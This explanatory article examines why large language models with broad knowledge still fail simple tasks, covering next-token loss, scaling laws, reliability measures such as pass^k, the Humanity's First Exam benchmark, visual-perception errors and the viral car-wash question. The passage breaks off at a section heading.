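# Why large language models with broad knowledge still give strange answers

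## What does pretraining teach, and what was scale expected to fix?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of human writing. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For years, developers have improved them largely by making them bigger, and the best now combine wide knowledge with odd gaps. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859 (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, includes a picture question that several companies' models get wrong.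 The question is how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them, and the answer is four.

Large language models can do hard tasks well yet fail tasks that people find easier, an unevenness researchers call jaggedness. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, partly explains this, as does the fact that more pretraining reliably improves some abilities but not others.

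### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a list of 50,257 tokens, and the web pages in its training data averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token on the list. Pretraining compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. No person has to mark anything as true or false, because the next token in the text is used as the correct answer.

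The loss measures how well this is going. For a text of n tokens it is

L = −(1/n) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂) + … + ln p(xₙ)]

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to token number i after seeing all the tokens before it. A token that received probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. One that received a half adds 0.69, and one that received a hundredth adds 4.61. (The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one.) Lower is better.

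Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia" and the next three tokens are "is", "Canberra" and a full stop. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 incurs penalties of 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and its loss is the average, 0.34. If the model instead favoured "Sydney" and gave "Canberra" a probability of only 0.01, the penalty on that token would be 4.61 and the loss would rise to 1.80.

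The example also shows why a simple training task can teach so much. A model cannot reliably give "Canberra" a high probability unless its parameters encode that fact in some form. Good prediction also requires grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good predictor gives "are" a higher probability than "is", which requires matching the verb to "keys" rather than to the nearer noun. Memorized sentences help little with a prompt like "Anna is older than Ben, and Ben is older than Carla, so the youngest is", because the names and their order can vary endlessly. A model with some procedure for working out the answer will predict better than one without. Nobody programs these procedures in. Training favors them wherever they lower the loss, so a given procedure may be general or narrow.

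GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, showed how much a model could learn from pretraining alone. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it as a base model, which is a model with no training after pretraining. It correctly answered 64.3% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA when the prompt contained only an instruction, and 71.2% when the prompt also included worked examples. It could also unscramble words and use an invented word in a sentence after seeing it defined once.

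### Why researchers expected growth to help

Kaplan and colleagues had already supplied the main reason for building something that large. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss fell along a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. When neither data nor training time was the limit, the law for a model with N parameters was

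L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

so that each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The shape of the network, deep and narrow or shallow and wide, made very little difference. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending at the upper end, though they noted that it had to flatten eventually. A formula like this, which they called a scaling law, let a developer estimate before spending the money what loss a larger model would reach, and they expected larger models to perform better on the strength of it.

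GPT-3 tested that expectation at more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. Brown and colleagues reasoned that learning a task from examples in the prompt draws on many skills stored in the parameters, so it might improve with size as the loss did. They trained seven smaller versions for comparison. Average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose steadily with size when the prompt contained only an instruction, and faster when it also contained examples. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that several participants at a workshop on GPT-3 expected the trend to continue well beyond that model's size.

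The scaling law that researchers now cite most often came two years later. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a bigger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is again the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. It is above zero because most sentences can continue in more than one way, and even a perfect predictor can't know which one the writer chose. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

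Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing model size and training data in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most new computing power into size, and most large models of the time followed that pattern. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice with Chinchilla, which used the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks.

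The constants themselves turned out to be somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study from the research organization Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure by reading the position and color of each dot, and fitted the formula again. They got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The discrepancy arose because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting error over the data points instead of summing it, which made their fitting program stop too early, and because their paper printed rounded exponents. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, which contradicted the paper's other two methods and Chinchilla's own design. The refit implies about 20, which agrees with both, so the correction mostly supports the paper's advice. A further check, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla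 Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), found discrepancies of up to 15.2% between different accounts of the models' sizes, but the main results held despite them. The ratio of 20 is only a rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train small models on far more text than that, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

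With the refitted constants it is easy to see where the loss of a given model comes from.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.8172 | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |

About 92% of Chinchilla's predicted loss is loss that no model could remove. The rest shrinks slowly, since halving the part that depends on model size takes about seven times as many parameters. But a small difference in average loss can accompany a large difference in what models can do. Chinchilla and Gopher differ by only 0.026 nats per token in predicted loss, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

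Nobody has a settled explanation of why the loss follows a power law. Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theory for their laws, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the question as open. The forecasts rest on a curve that has fitted well over a very wide range, which is good evidence about the loss but much weaker evidence about any one skill.

### What a falling average can hide

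Suppose one token in every 100,000 tests a certain skill, such as tracking which objects in a description are hidden behind others. A model without the skill has a loss of 5 on those tokens, so it gives the right token a probability of about 0.7%. A model that has mastered it has a loss of 0.1, or a probability of about 90%. That difference takes the model from useless to fairly dependable on tasks that need the skill. Yet it lowers the average loss over all tokens by only 4.9/100,000, or about 0.00005, which is roughly 1/500 of the gap in average loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

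Conversely, a model's average loss can keep falling as it gets better at predicting names, phrasing and punctuation, while its loss on those rare tokens stays at 5. The lack of progress on the rare tokens would not be visible in the average loss curve.

A model may still learn rare skills. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens would include 14 million of the kind in the example, which may be enough, since each one adjusts the parameters. But the average loss is almost no guide to whether the model has learned such a skill, so someone has to test for it directly. Benchmarks such as SimpleBench, a set of everyday questions with a catch, are designed for this.

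Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a large model's loss is predictable but its particular abilities are not. Any single task is a tiny part of everything the model might write, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss changes smoothly. They compared this to the weather, which is harder to forecast for one day than as an average over a season. Their clearest example was three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family, where the point at which addition would begin to work could not be predicted from the smooth loss curve. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model got 80%.

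Some of that suddenness may come from the scoring. A sum is right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 43% of the time, and the digits are independent, it gets 8% of the sums right. At 93% per digit, it gets 80% right. Steady progress on the parts of a task can therefore look like a jump in performance on the whole task. This helps forecasters only if someone measured the parts beforehand, and for most everyday skills nobody had.

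The researchers who built these systems knew about the gap. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide qualitative changes in what models can do, and left later work to determine whether a lower loss meant better performance on real tasks. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 sometimes contradicted itself over longer passages and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt if you put it in the fridge, even though it did well on a standard test of physical common sense. So in 2020 researchers had firm reason to expect the loss to fall, and they hoped that abilities would improve on average. The scaling laws did not predict that every simple mistake would disappear.

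### Likely text and good answers

A more basic mismatch underlies the problem of averages. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that people wrote, but someone who asks a question wants a correct and sensible answer.

Much of what people write is correct, and a base model would be of little use otherwise. But what people usually write is sometimes wrong or unsuited to the question. If enough writers believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a good predictor of their writing has to give "Sydney" some probability. Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had GPT-3 continue sentences such as "The detective was a". For 83% of 388 occupations, a word for a man was more probable than a word for a woman. That may be a fair summary of what people have written, but it is a poor basis for a statement about any particular detective.

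The loss also doesn't account for the consequences of an error. A model that divides its probability evenly between "big" and "large" receives a penalty of 0.69 whichever comes next, the same as if it had divided it evenly between "safe" and "unsafe". Brown and colleagues listed this among the limits of their method, writing that the objective "weights every token equally" and doesn't distinguish the tokens that matter most. They thought that scaling up pure prediction would probably run into limits, and they proposed learning the objective from people, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and adding images, all of which developers have since done.

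Most of that work happens in post-training, which means all training after pretraining. Developers keep adjusting the same parameters, now using example answers, human ratings of the model's answers (the approach OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022), and tasks whose results a program can check. The model is now trained towards answers that raters like or that pass the check, instead of towards probable text. This is closer to what users want, though raters can prefer a wrong answer and a program can fail to catch one.

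Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering. The steps help partly because they give the model more computation. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a model that must answer at once has about the same amount of computation for an easy question as for a hard one. Writing a thousand tokens of intermediate steps gives it about a thousand times as much, and the model uses the steps it has already written to predict what comes next. Many current models let the user choose how much reasoning to allow, a setting known as reasoning effort.

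Whether or not it reasons first, a model produces probabilities for the next token, and software turns these into text by sampling. The software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them as they are, a temperature of 0.5 makes them about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 0 always takes the likelier one. With any temperature above zero, the same question can get a different answer on a second attempt.

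A single accuracy figure therefore leaves something out, and researchers use two further measures to supply it. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. pass^k is the chance that all k are correct. Kelly and colleagues estimate both by asking each question n times and counting the correct answers, c:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Take a model that answers a question correctly on five attempts out of six. Its ordinary accuracy is 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, since any four of the six attempts must include a correct one, and its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. All three numbers describe the same six answers.

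Whether pass@k or pass^k matters more depends on who can catch the mistakes. A mathematician with a proof checker can use pass@k, because the checker rejects failed attempts and only one has to succeed. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify, and independent mathematicians announced the next day that several checkers had accepted it, according to Williams. Someone who asks a chatbot about the coffee mugs usually gets one attempt and has no checker. For a business that sends a model thousands of such questions a day, pass^k is much closer to the right measure.

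## Which simple tasks do the strongest models still fail?

The word "jagged" entered the study of AI in 2023, when Dell'Acqua and colleagues used it in research on how AI affects knowledge workers. They observed that people can't reliably tell whether a model can do a task from how hard it looks. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote of "jagged intelligence" the next year, and the phrase spread. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar observation in 1988, when he pointed out that high-level reasoning took computers relatively little computation and basic perception took far more. That describes the models of late 2026 fairly well, since most of the simple questions they still get wrong involve looking at a picture.

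### Measuring unevenness

People are uneven too, so jaggedness needs a reference point. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed comparing a model with the human average on each task. A model whose strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern then counts as smooth, and a model is jagged only to the extent that its pattern differs. For task i they compute

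zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

where xᵢ is the model's score, μᵢ is the average human score and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the human scores, a measure of how widely people differ. They cap each result at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill can't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped values over all N tasks:

J = √[(1/N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²]

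where z̄ is their mean. A model that beats the average person by the same margin on every task has an index of 0, and so does a model that trails by the same margin on every task.

Morris and colleagues illustrated the method with two of Google's Gemini models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-problem mathematics competition, on which their human comparison group averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles about patterns in colored grids, on which people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

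| Model | AIME score | z | ARC-AGI-1 score | z | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better on both tests and also smoother, because it improved more where its predecessor was weak. But the older model had already solved most of the AIME problems, which left little room for improvement there. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have z-values of 2.50 and 1.57, which gives an index of 0.47 even though it showed no weakness on either test. The index depends heavily on which tests it includes and how high their ceilings are. Morris and colleagues offered their figures only as an illustration and left measuring real models to later work.

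An index built from average scores also misses a different kind of unevenness, where a model answers the same question correctly on most attempts and wrongly on the others.

### Fundamental, application-specific and robustness failures

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the research, sorts failures into three types and covers that second kind separately.

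Fundamental failures come from how language models are built or trained, so they appear across many tasks. One example is interference from earlier information. If someone tells a model that a meeting is on Monday and later says it has moved to Thursday, the model may still answer "Monday" when asked for the day. The survey reports that this interference is much stronger in models than in people. Models also tend to stick to a learned pattern after the context has changed.

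GPT-4 struggled with tasks that require working out what another person believes, such as what someone would expect to find in a box with the wrong label. These tasks are trivial for children. Song and colleagues classify this difficulty as an application-specific limitation, meaning one that belongs to a particular area in which people expect competence.

Robustness failures are cases where performance looks adequate but changes when somebody rewords the question, reorders the options or adds an irrelevant detail.

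The types of failure overlap. Song and colleagues classify the effect of the order of information as both a fundamental failure and a robustness failure, since "robustness" describes how a failure looks from outside and "fundamental" describes where it comes from. It is harder to establish that a failure is fundamental. The survey's proposed causes include the way a model's attention (the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens against each other) spreads out over complicated inputs, the next-token objective, and the lack of experience acting in the world. It also suggests that models pick up biases from the people who wrote the training text and those who rated the answers. But much of its evidence comes from older models. GPT-3 failed most tests of reasoning about what other people believe, while o1-mini, an early reasoning model, passed many of the standard ones but made mistakes when researchers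 changed them slightly. A failure that fades in newer models may have been fundamental to the older ones but not to language models in general.

### Humanity's First Exam

The best recent evidence on the strongest models comes from Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 short prompts, some with an image, in 20 categories such as counting, arithmetic and following instructions. One is the question about coffee mugs without steam, and another shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word, in order. Models from more than one company get each of these two prompts wrong at least some of the time.

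The prompts come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question, called the seed, and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, as Faisal explained in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026). Each of the 18 models answered every prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code.

Two scores summarize a family. Family pass@4 credits a model for solving the family at least once in repeated attempts. Family pass^4 requires four correct answers out of four on each of the four prompts, so all 16 have to be right. Applying the pass^k formula to each prompt and multiplying the results gives

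family pass^4 = C(c₁, 4)/15 × C(c₂, 4)/15 × C(c₃, 4)/15 × C(c₄, 4)/15

where c₁ to c₄ are the numbers of correct answers in six attempts at each prompt, and 15 is the number of ways to choose four attempts from six. The measure is severe. A model that answers three of the prompts correctly every time and slips once on the fourth has 23 correct answers out of 24, or 96%. Its family pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

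The leading models look close to perfect on single attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of answers right, its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 97.3%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 96.8%. The top five all scored between 96% and 98% and reached 100% on family pass@4, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Astra led that measure with 92.4%, and Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell outside the top five with 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

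Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two family scores the Family Reliability Gap. It ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Even the model that scored 18.6% had a family pass@4 of at least 98.5%. So nearly all these failures are robustness failures in Song and colleagues' sense, because the models can do the tasks but the weaker ones can't do them reliably.

Astra's errors are also concentrated in a small number of families, where it goes wrong repeatedly, and it is very dependable on the rest. It got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families. If its 2.2% of wrong answers had been spread at random, it would have done so in only about 70%.

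Small differences in rank mean little, because with 136 families the margin of error is up to about 4 points either way for Astra and 7 for Carbon. The scores also depend on how much reasoning each model was set to do.

### How the choice of questions affects the scores

Kelly and colleagues began with failures that people shared widely on X and Reddit after new models came out. They used these and other lists of known failures to assemble 500 trial prompts, from which they identified the separate abilities involved. They then wrote new questions, so that the exact wording could not have been in any model's training data.

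A new question became a seed only if it tested a single ability, was simple to explain, and could be solved without expertise. A failure on it also had to look absurd in a model that is otherwise so capable. In May and June 2026 the researchers gave each candidate four times to each of five models (GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Google's Gemini 3.1) and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. In all, 321 seeds met the requirements, and at most 136 of them, one for each family, can have ended up in the exam.

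The results don't show how often the best model fails easy questions in general, because the researchers discarded every seed that all five earlier models answered perfectly. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, wrote that the best model still fails roughly one in thirteen easy questions, but that figure refers to families of questions, each needing 16 correct answers. Suppose that out of 1,000 easy questions from daily life, 900 are of the kind the earlier models never missed. A new model that also never misses those, and gets 2% of the other 100 wrong, makes two mistakes in 1,000, an error rate of 0.2%. A test drawn only from the other 100 would show an error rate of 2%, ten times as high.

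The filter was fairly easy to pass, however. Even if each of the five models answers a question correctly 98% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 attempts is about one in three. Some seeds probably passed because of a single unlucky answer, or because the small, cheap Flash-Lite failed them. This helps explain how models released a few months later could score 97% on questions selected for difficulty.

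Everyday error rates could also be higher than those on the exam, because its prompts are short and complete and each has one right answer, while people often leave out something important or ask for work with many steps. Rojas makes a similar point about research questions and coding. The exam is good evidence that simple failures persist in the strongest models and fair evidence about where they occur, but it can't measure how often ordinary users will encounter them.

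According to Faisal, at least three out of four independent raters answered each seed in the final set correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The top five models averaged more than that on single attempts, even though the questions had been chosen partly because people find them easy. The 85.8% can't be compared with the raters' score, because the raters answered each question once and the models had to get it right all 16 times. If people had a random 9.2% chance of error on each attempt, they would get a question right all 16 times only about a fifth of the time. Human mistakes are surely not that random, but we can't conclude from these figures that people are more consistent than Astra on this exam.

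It seems much stranger when a model miscounts some mugs than when a tired person does, because the model can also produce research-level mathematics. The "shock value" check selected for exactly that contrast.

### Why pictures cause most of the errors

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects another 23%, as Rojas reported in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026). The exam had 316 prompts with images and 228 with only text. Image prompts produced about twice as many wrong answers per prompt as text-only prompts, or more if some of the other 27% of wrong answers were also on image prompts.

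Part of the reason is probably how a model receives an image. In the usual design, software cuts the picture into a grid of small squares, called patches. A separate neural network, the vision encoder, converts the patches into lists of numbers, which the language model takes in alongside the text tokens. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, cut into patches 16 pixels across, gives 64 rows of 64, or 4,096 patches. Many systems then merge neighboring patches to save computation. Merging them in groups of four would leave 1,024 lists for the whole picture.

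A wisp of steam may cover parts of two or three image patches. The numbers that encode those patches also have to represent the mug, the table and the light, so the steam's faint outline can be lost. In a written question, the word "not" normally has its own token, so a model that overlooks it has received the word but failed to use it.

Training may make this worse. Vision encoders often learn by matching pictures to their captions. An encoder can easily match a picture to "coffee on a café table" without recording how many mugs are steaming, so training does little to preserve that detail. Captions also seldom include what is missing from a picture or which object is to the left of another. As with rare tokens in pretraining, average performance can improve while these skills stay weak. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish few details of how their current models process images, so it is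 uncertain how closely this account fits them.

Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. A possible explanation is that models reason by writing more text. A model can copy out the relevant part of a written question exactly, work through it and check the result against the original. With a picture, the first step is usually to describe part of it, such as "the second mug from the left is steaming". If that description is wrong, careful logic afterwards will lead to the wrong answer. Reasoning may still help somewhat, because the model can consult the numbers that the encoder produced from the image again at each step. But those numbers don't change, so the model can't recover a detail that the encoder lost.

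A person in doubt would look more closely. Some AI products can do something similar by running code that crops and enlarges part of the picture, so the encoder processes that part at a higher resolution. Kelly and colleagues excluded such tools to test the model itself. A chatbot with these tools may do better on the mugs than its exam score suggests.

### When the model expects to see something else

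Some errors match what is normally true of the object rather than what is in the picture, so lost detail can't be the whole explanation. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things, for instance by adding a leg to an animal or a fourth stripe to a three-stripe logo. Leading models of the time counted correctly on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged about 17% across seven kinds of image and about 2% on animals, and they mostly gave the usual number.

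A model could get the unaltered pictures right without counting, because its training text often mentions that dogs have four legs, but it has to count to get the altered ones right. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose by about 21 points, although the object to be counted was the same. This suggests that the familiar scene had been prompting the stock answer and that the model had at least some of the visual information it needed. Legs may also be easier to pick out against a plain background, and the experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributes. More reasoning raised accuracy to about 40%, but reasoning beyond that point lowered it.

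These models date from the first half of 2025, so the percentages don't necessarily apply to those on sale now. The distinction is still useful. A sharper view of the image is the remedy if the encoder has lost a detail, but it may change little if the model has the detail and answers from expectation anyway.

Reading a clock with hands probably involves both problems. The minute hand moves six degrees a minute, so a small error in judging its angle gives the wrong time, and confusing the two hands makes the time wrong by hours. Photographs of clocks are also unrepresentative, because advertisers like to set the hands at about ten past ten. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, an annual survey of the field, reported that the best model read clocks with hands correctly only about half the time. The report came out in the spring, before the release of GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4.

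More recent scores on harder visual questions are not much higher. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, runs the benchmark Humanity's Sixth Sense with the company Elorian. It tests what they call intuitive visual reasoning, using still images and video. Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads with 55.4%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 53.6%. Their margins of error are about 4 points, so the two are effectively tied. GPT-6.1 Sol is third with 46.6%.

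The same family of models can score 97% in single attempts on Humanity's First Exam and near 50% on a benchmark with different images and more demanding questions. The exam contains questions that nearly everyone can answer and that some model failed once, so a score of 97% doesn't mean that only the last few percent of visual ability is missing.

### What remains in text

Models make fewer of these errors on text, but they still make some. Thirteen of the text-only families in Humanity's First Exam are classed as constraint satisfaction. Their prompts give strict instructions about format or about what to leave out, so the model must avoid the answer it would normally write. For example, a prompt might ask for a paragraph without the letter "e". Eight more families involve manipulating symbols by a rule while ignoring their meaning, and three involve basic arithmetic with whole numbers or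 money.

In these cases the model is given the whole question in an exact form, but the likely wording of an answer conflicts with the rule it has to follow. Extra reasoning does help here, because the model can draft an answer, check it against the instruction and correct it. On SimpleBench, which also uses text alone, Claude Fable has scored 81.9%, compared with 83.7% for a group of nine people, and the benchmark's claim that people do better is now crossed out.

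Only four of the 136 families in Humanity's First Exam test common sense and physical reasoning. The exam therefore provides little evidence about how models handle questions that are easy to read and compute but require noticing an unstated fact, such as that a car must be at the car wash to be washed there.

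## Why do models advise walking to a car wash?

On February 15, 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon named Kévin posted four chatbots' answers to the question of whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash his car. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, which would have left the car at home. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, reports that the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. According to Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, had told several chatbots some months earlier that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 meters away, and they also advised him to walk.

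The short distance given in the question strongly suggests walking. But the car has to be at the car wash, a requirement the question leaves out because most people take it for granted.

### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, put the question to 53 of them. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason, with no other instructions. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 11 answered correctly on a single attempt. Opper then asked every model ten more times, and only five said "drive" every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older, smaller 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 33 never said it, and the remaining 15 varied, including GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten.

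Nearly all the wrong answers reasoned that 50 meters is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Some of the right answers were no better reasoned, so a correct answer does not prove that a model took the car into account. Perplexity's Sonar argued for driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 meters. In the ten further attempts, it made the same argument but concluded "walk" every time.

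Opper also had the polling company Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people. Of these, 71.5% chose "drive", and seven of the 53 models did better than that. The figure probably understates how well people can do, because it includes anyone who pressed a button without reading. But some people probably did choose "walk" because the distance was short. For random picking alone to explain the wrong answers, 57% of the respondents would have had to pick at random.

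### Is it a fair question?

One common objection is that nobody would sincerely ask this. People who ask whether to walk or drive can normally do either, so a listener who assumes the asker is sensible may look for a reading in which walking works, such as the car already being at the car wash. Commenters on Hacker News (2026) pointed out that the question never gives the car's location. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, argued in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that such puzzles test whether a model can work out what the user intends, and she asked what the people who set them are trying to accomplish.

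*The Car Wash Test*, a blog post about the question, answers the objection with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers are expected to mention whatever the listener needs to know. If the car were somewhere unusual, a cooperative asker would mention it. Since the asker doesn't, the listener should assume the car is with its owner and in working order.

An experiment by Jo is better evidence than either argument. Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home and that the car, a 2022 Honda Civic, was parked in the driveway. The model still recommended driving in only 6 of 20 attempts. It had never recommended driving without these facts, so they helped somewhat, but uncertainty about where the car was can't explain the other 14 answers.

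The objection may still point to part of the cause. If people who write "should I walk or drive?" can nearly always do either, then the form of the question is a second cue to treat it as being about distance. Nobody has measured how much this contributes.

### How the cue and the constraint combine

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much the distance and the constraint each affect the answer. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because this let them read the models' probabilities directly. After each question they added the word "Final:" and recorded the probability that the next word would be "walk" or "drive". Their score is the difference between the logarithms:

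s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

A positive score favors walking and a negative one favors driving. If those are the only two answers, a score of s gives walking a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 2.2 means 90%. With the car wash 100 meters away, six of the seven models favored walking in all six wordings of the question, with average scores between 2.2 and 13.8. The models could not write out any reasoning first, so these scores describe only their immediate answers.

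Next, Li and colleagues varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. As a control, they asked about going for coffee over the same distances, where walking makes sense for short trips and driving for long ones. If a model's answer depended on the constraint that the car has to get to the car wash, its car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance. Only its coffee-shop score would start above zero and fall as the distance grew.

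In fact both scores fell with distance in every model. The car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but lay lower, by an average of between 2.0 and 10.1, depending on the model. Approximately,

s(car wash, d) = s(coffee shop, d) + δ

where d is the distance and δ is a negative number that represents the effect of the constraint. The constraint moves the curve down without flattening it.

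| Model | Coffee-shop score at 10 m | Car-wash score at 10 m | Coffee shop: first distance favoring driving | Car wash: first distance favoring driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a short distance adds 5 to the log-odds of walking and the need to bring the car subtracts 3. The total is +2, which gives walking a probability of about 88%. That need lowers the odds in favor of walking from about 148:1 to 7:1, but walking is still the more likely answer. If the car wash were farther away and the distance added only 1, the same need would bring the total to −2 and the probability of walking down to about 12%. The model would then seem to understand that the car has to be there, although it would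 have combined the two details in the same way.

This is roughly how GPT-OSS-120B, the one exception, got the question right. It favored driving in all six wordings, but it only slightly preferred walking even when the coffee shop was 10 meters away, so a modest effect from the constraint was enough to change its answer. In Opper's trial, where it had to give a reason, the same model chose "drive" only once in ten attempts.

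Li and colleagues support their account with the correlation between the two curves, which was at least 0.80 for every model in three scenarios. That is fairly weak evidence, because two curves that both fall with distance will correlate well even if one hardly falls. The scores at short distances are more convincing. Six models scored well above zero there, while a model that followed the constraint would score below zero. The effect of the constraint wasn't quite constant, since for Qwen3-4B it was 13.9 at 10 meters and 10.1 on average. Because the coffee-shop question uses different words, part of the gap may also come from the mention of a car rather than from the constraint.

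The other two scenarios, a gas station and a tire shop, gave similar curves. But the tire question is a doubtful test because it counts driving as correct for someone with a flat tire. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues give driving on a flat as an example of an action that a hidden constraint rules out.

### Taking the constraint away

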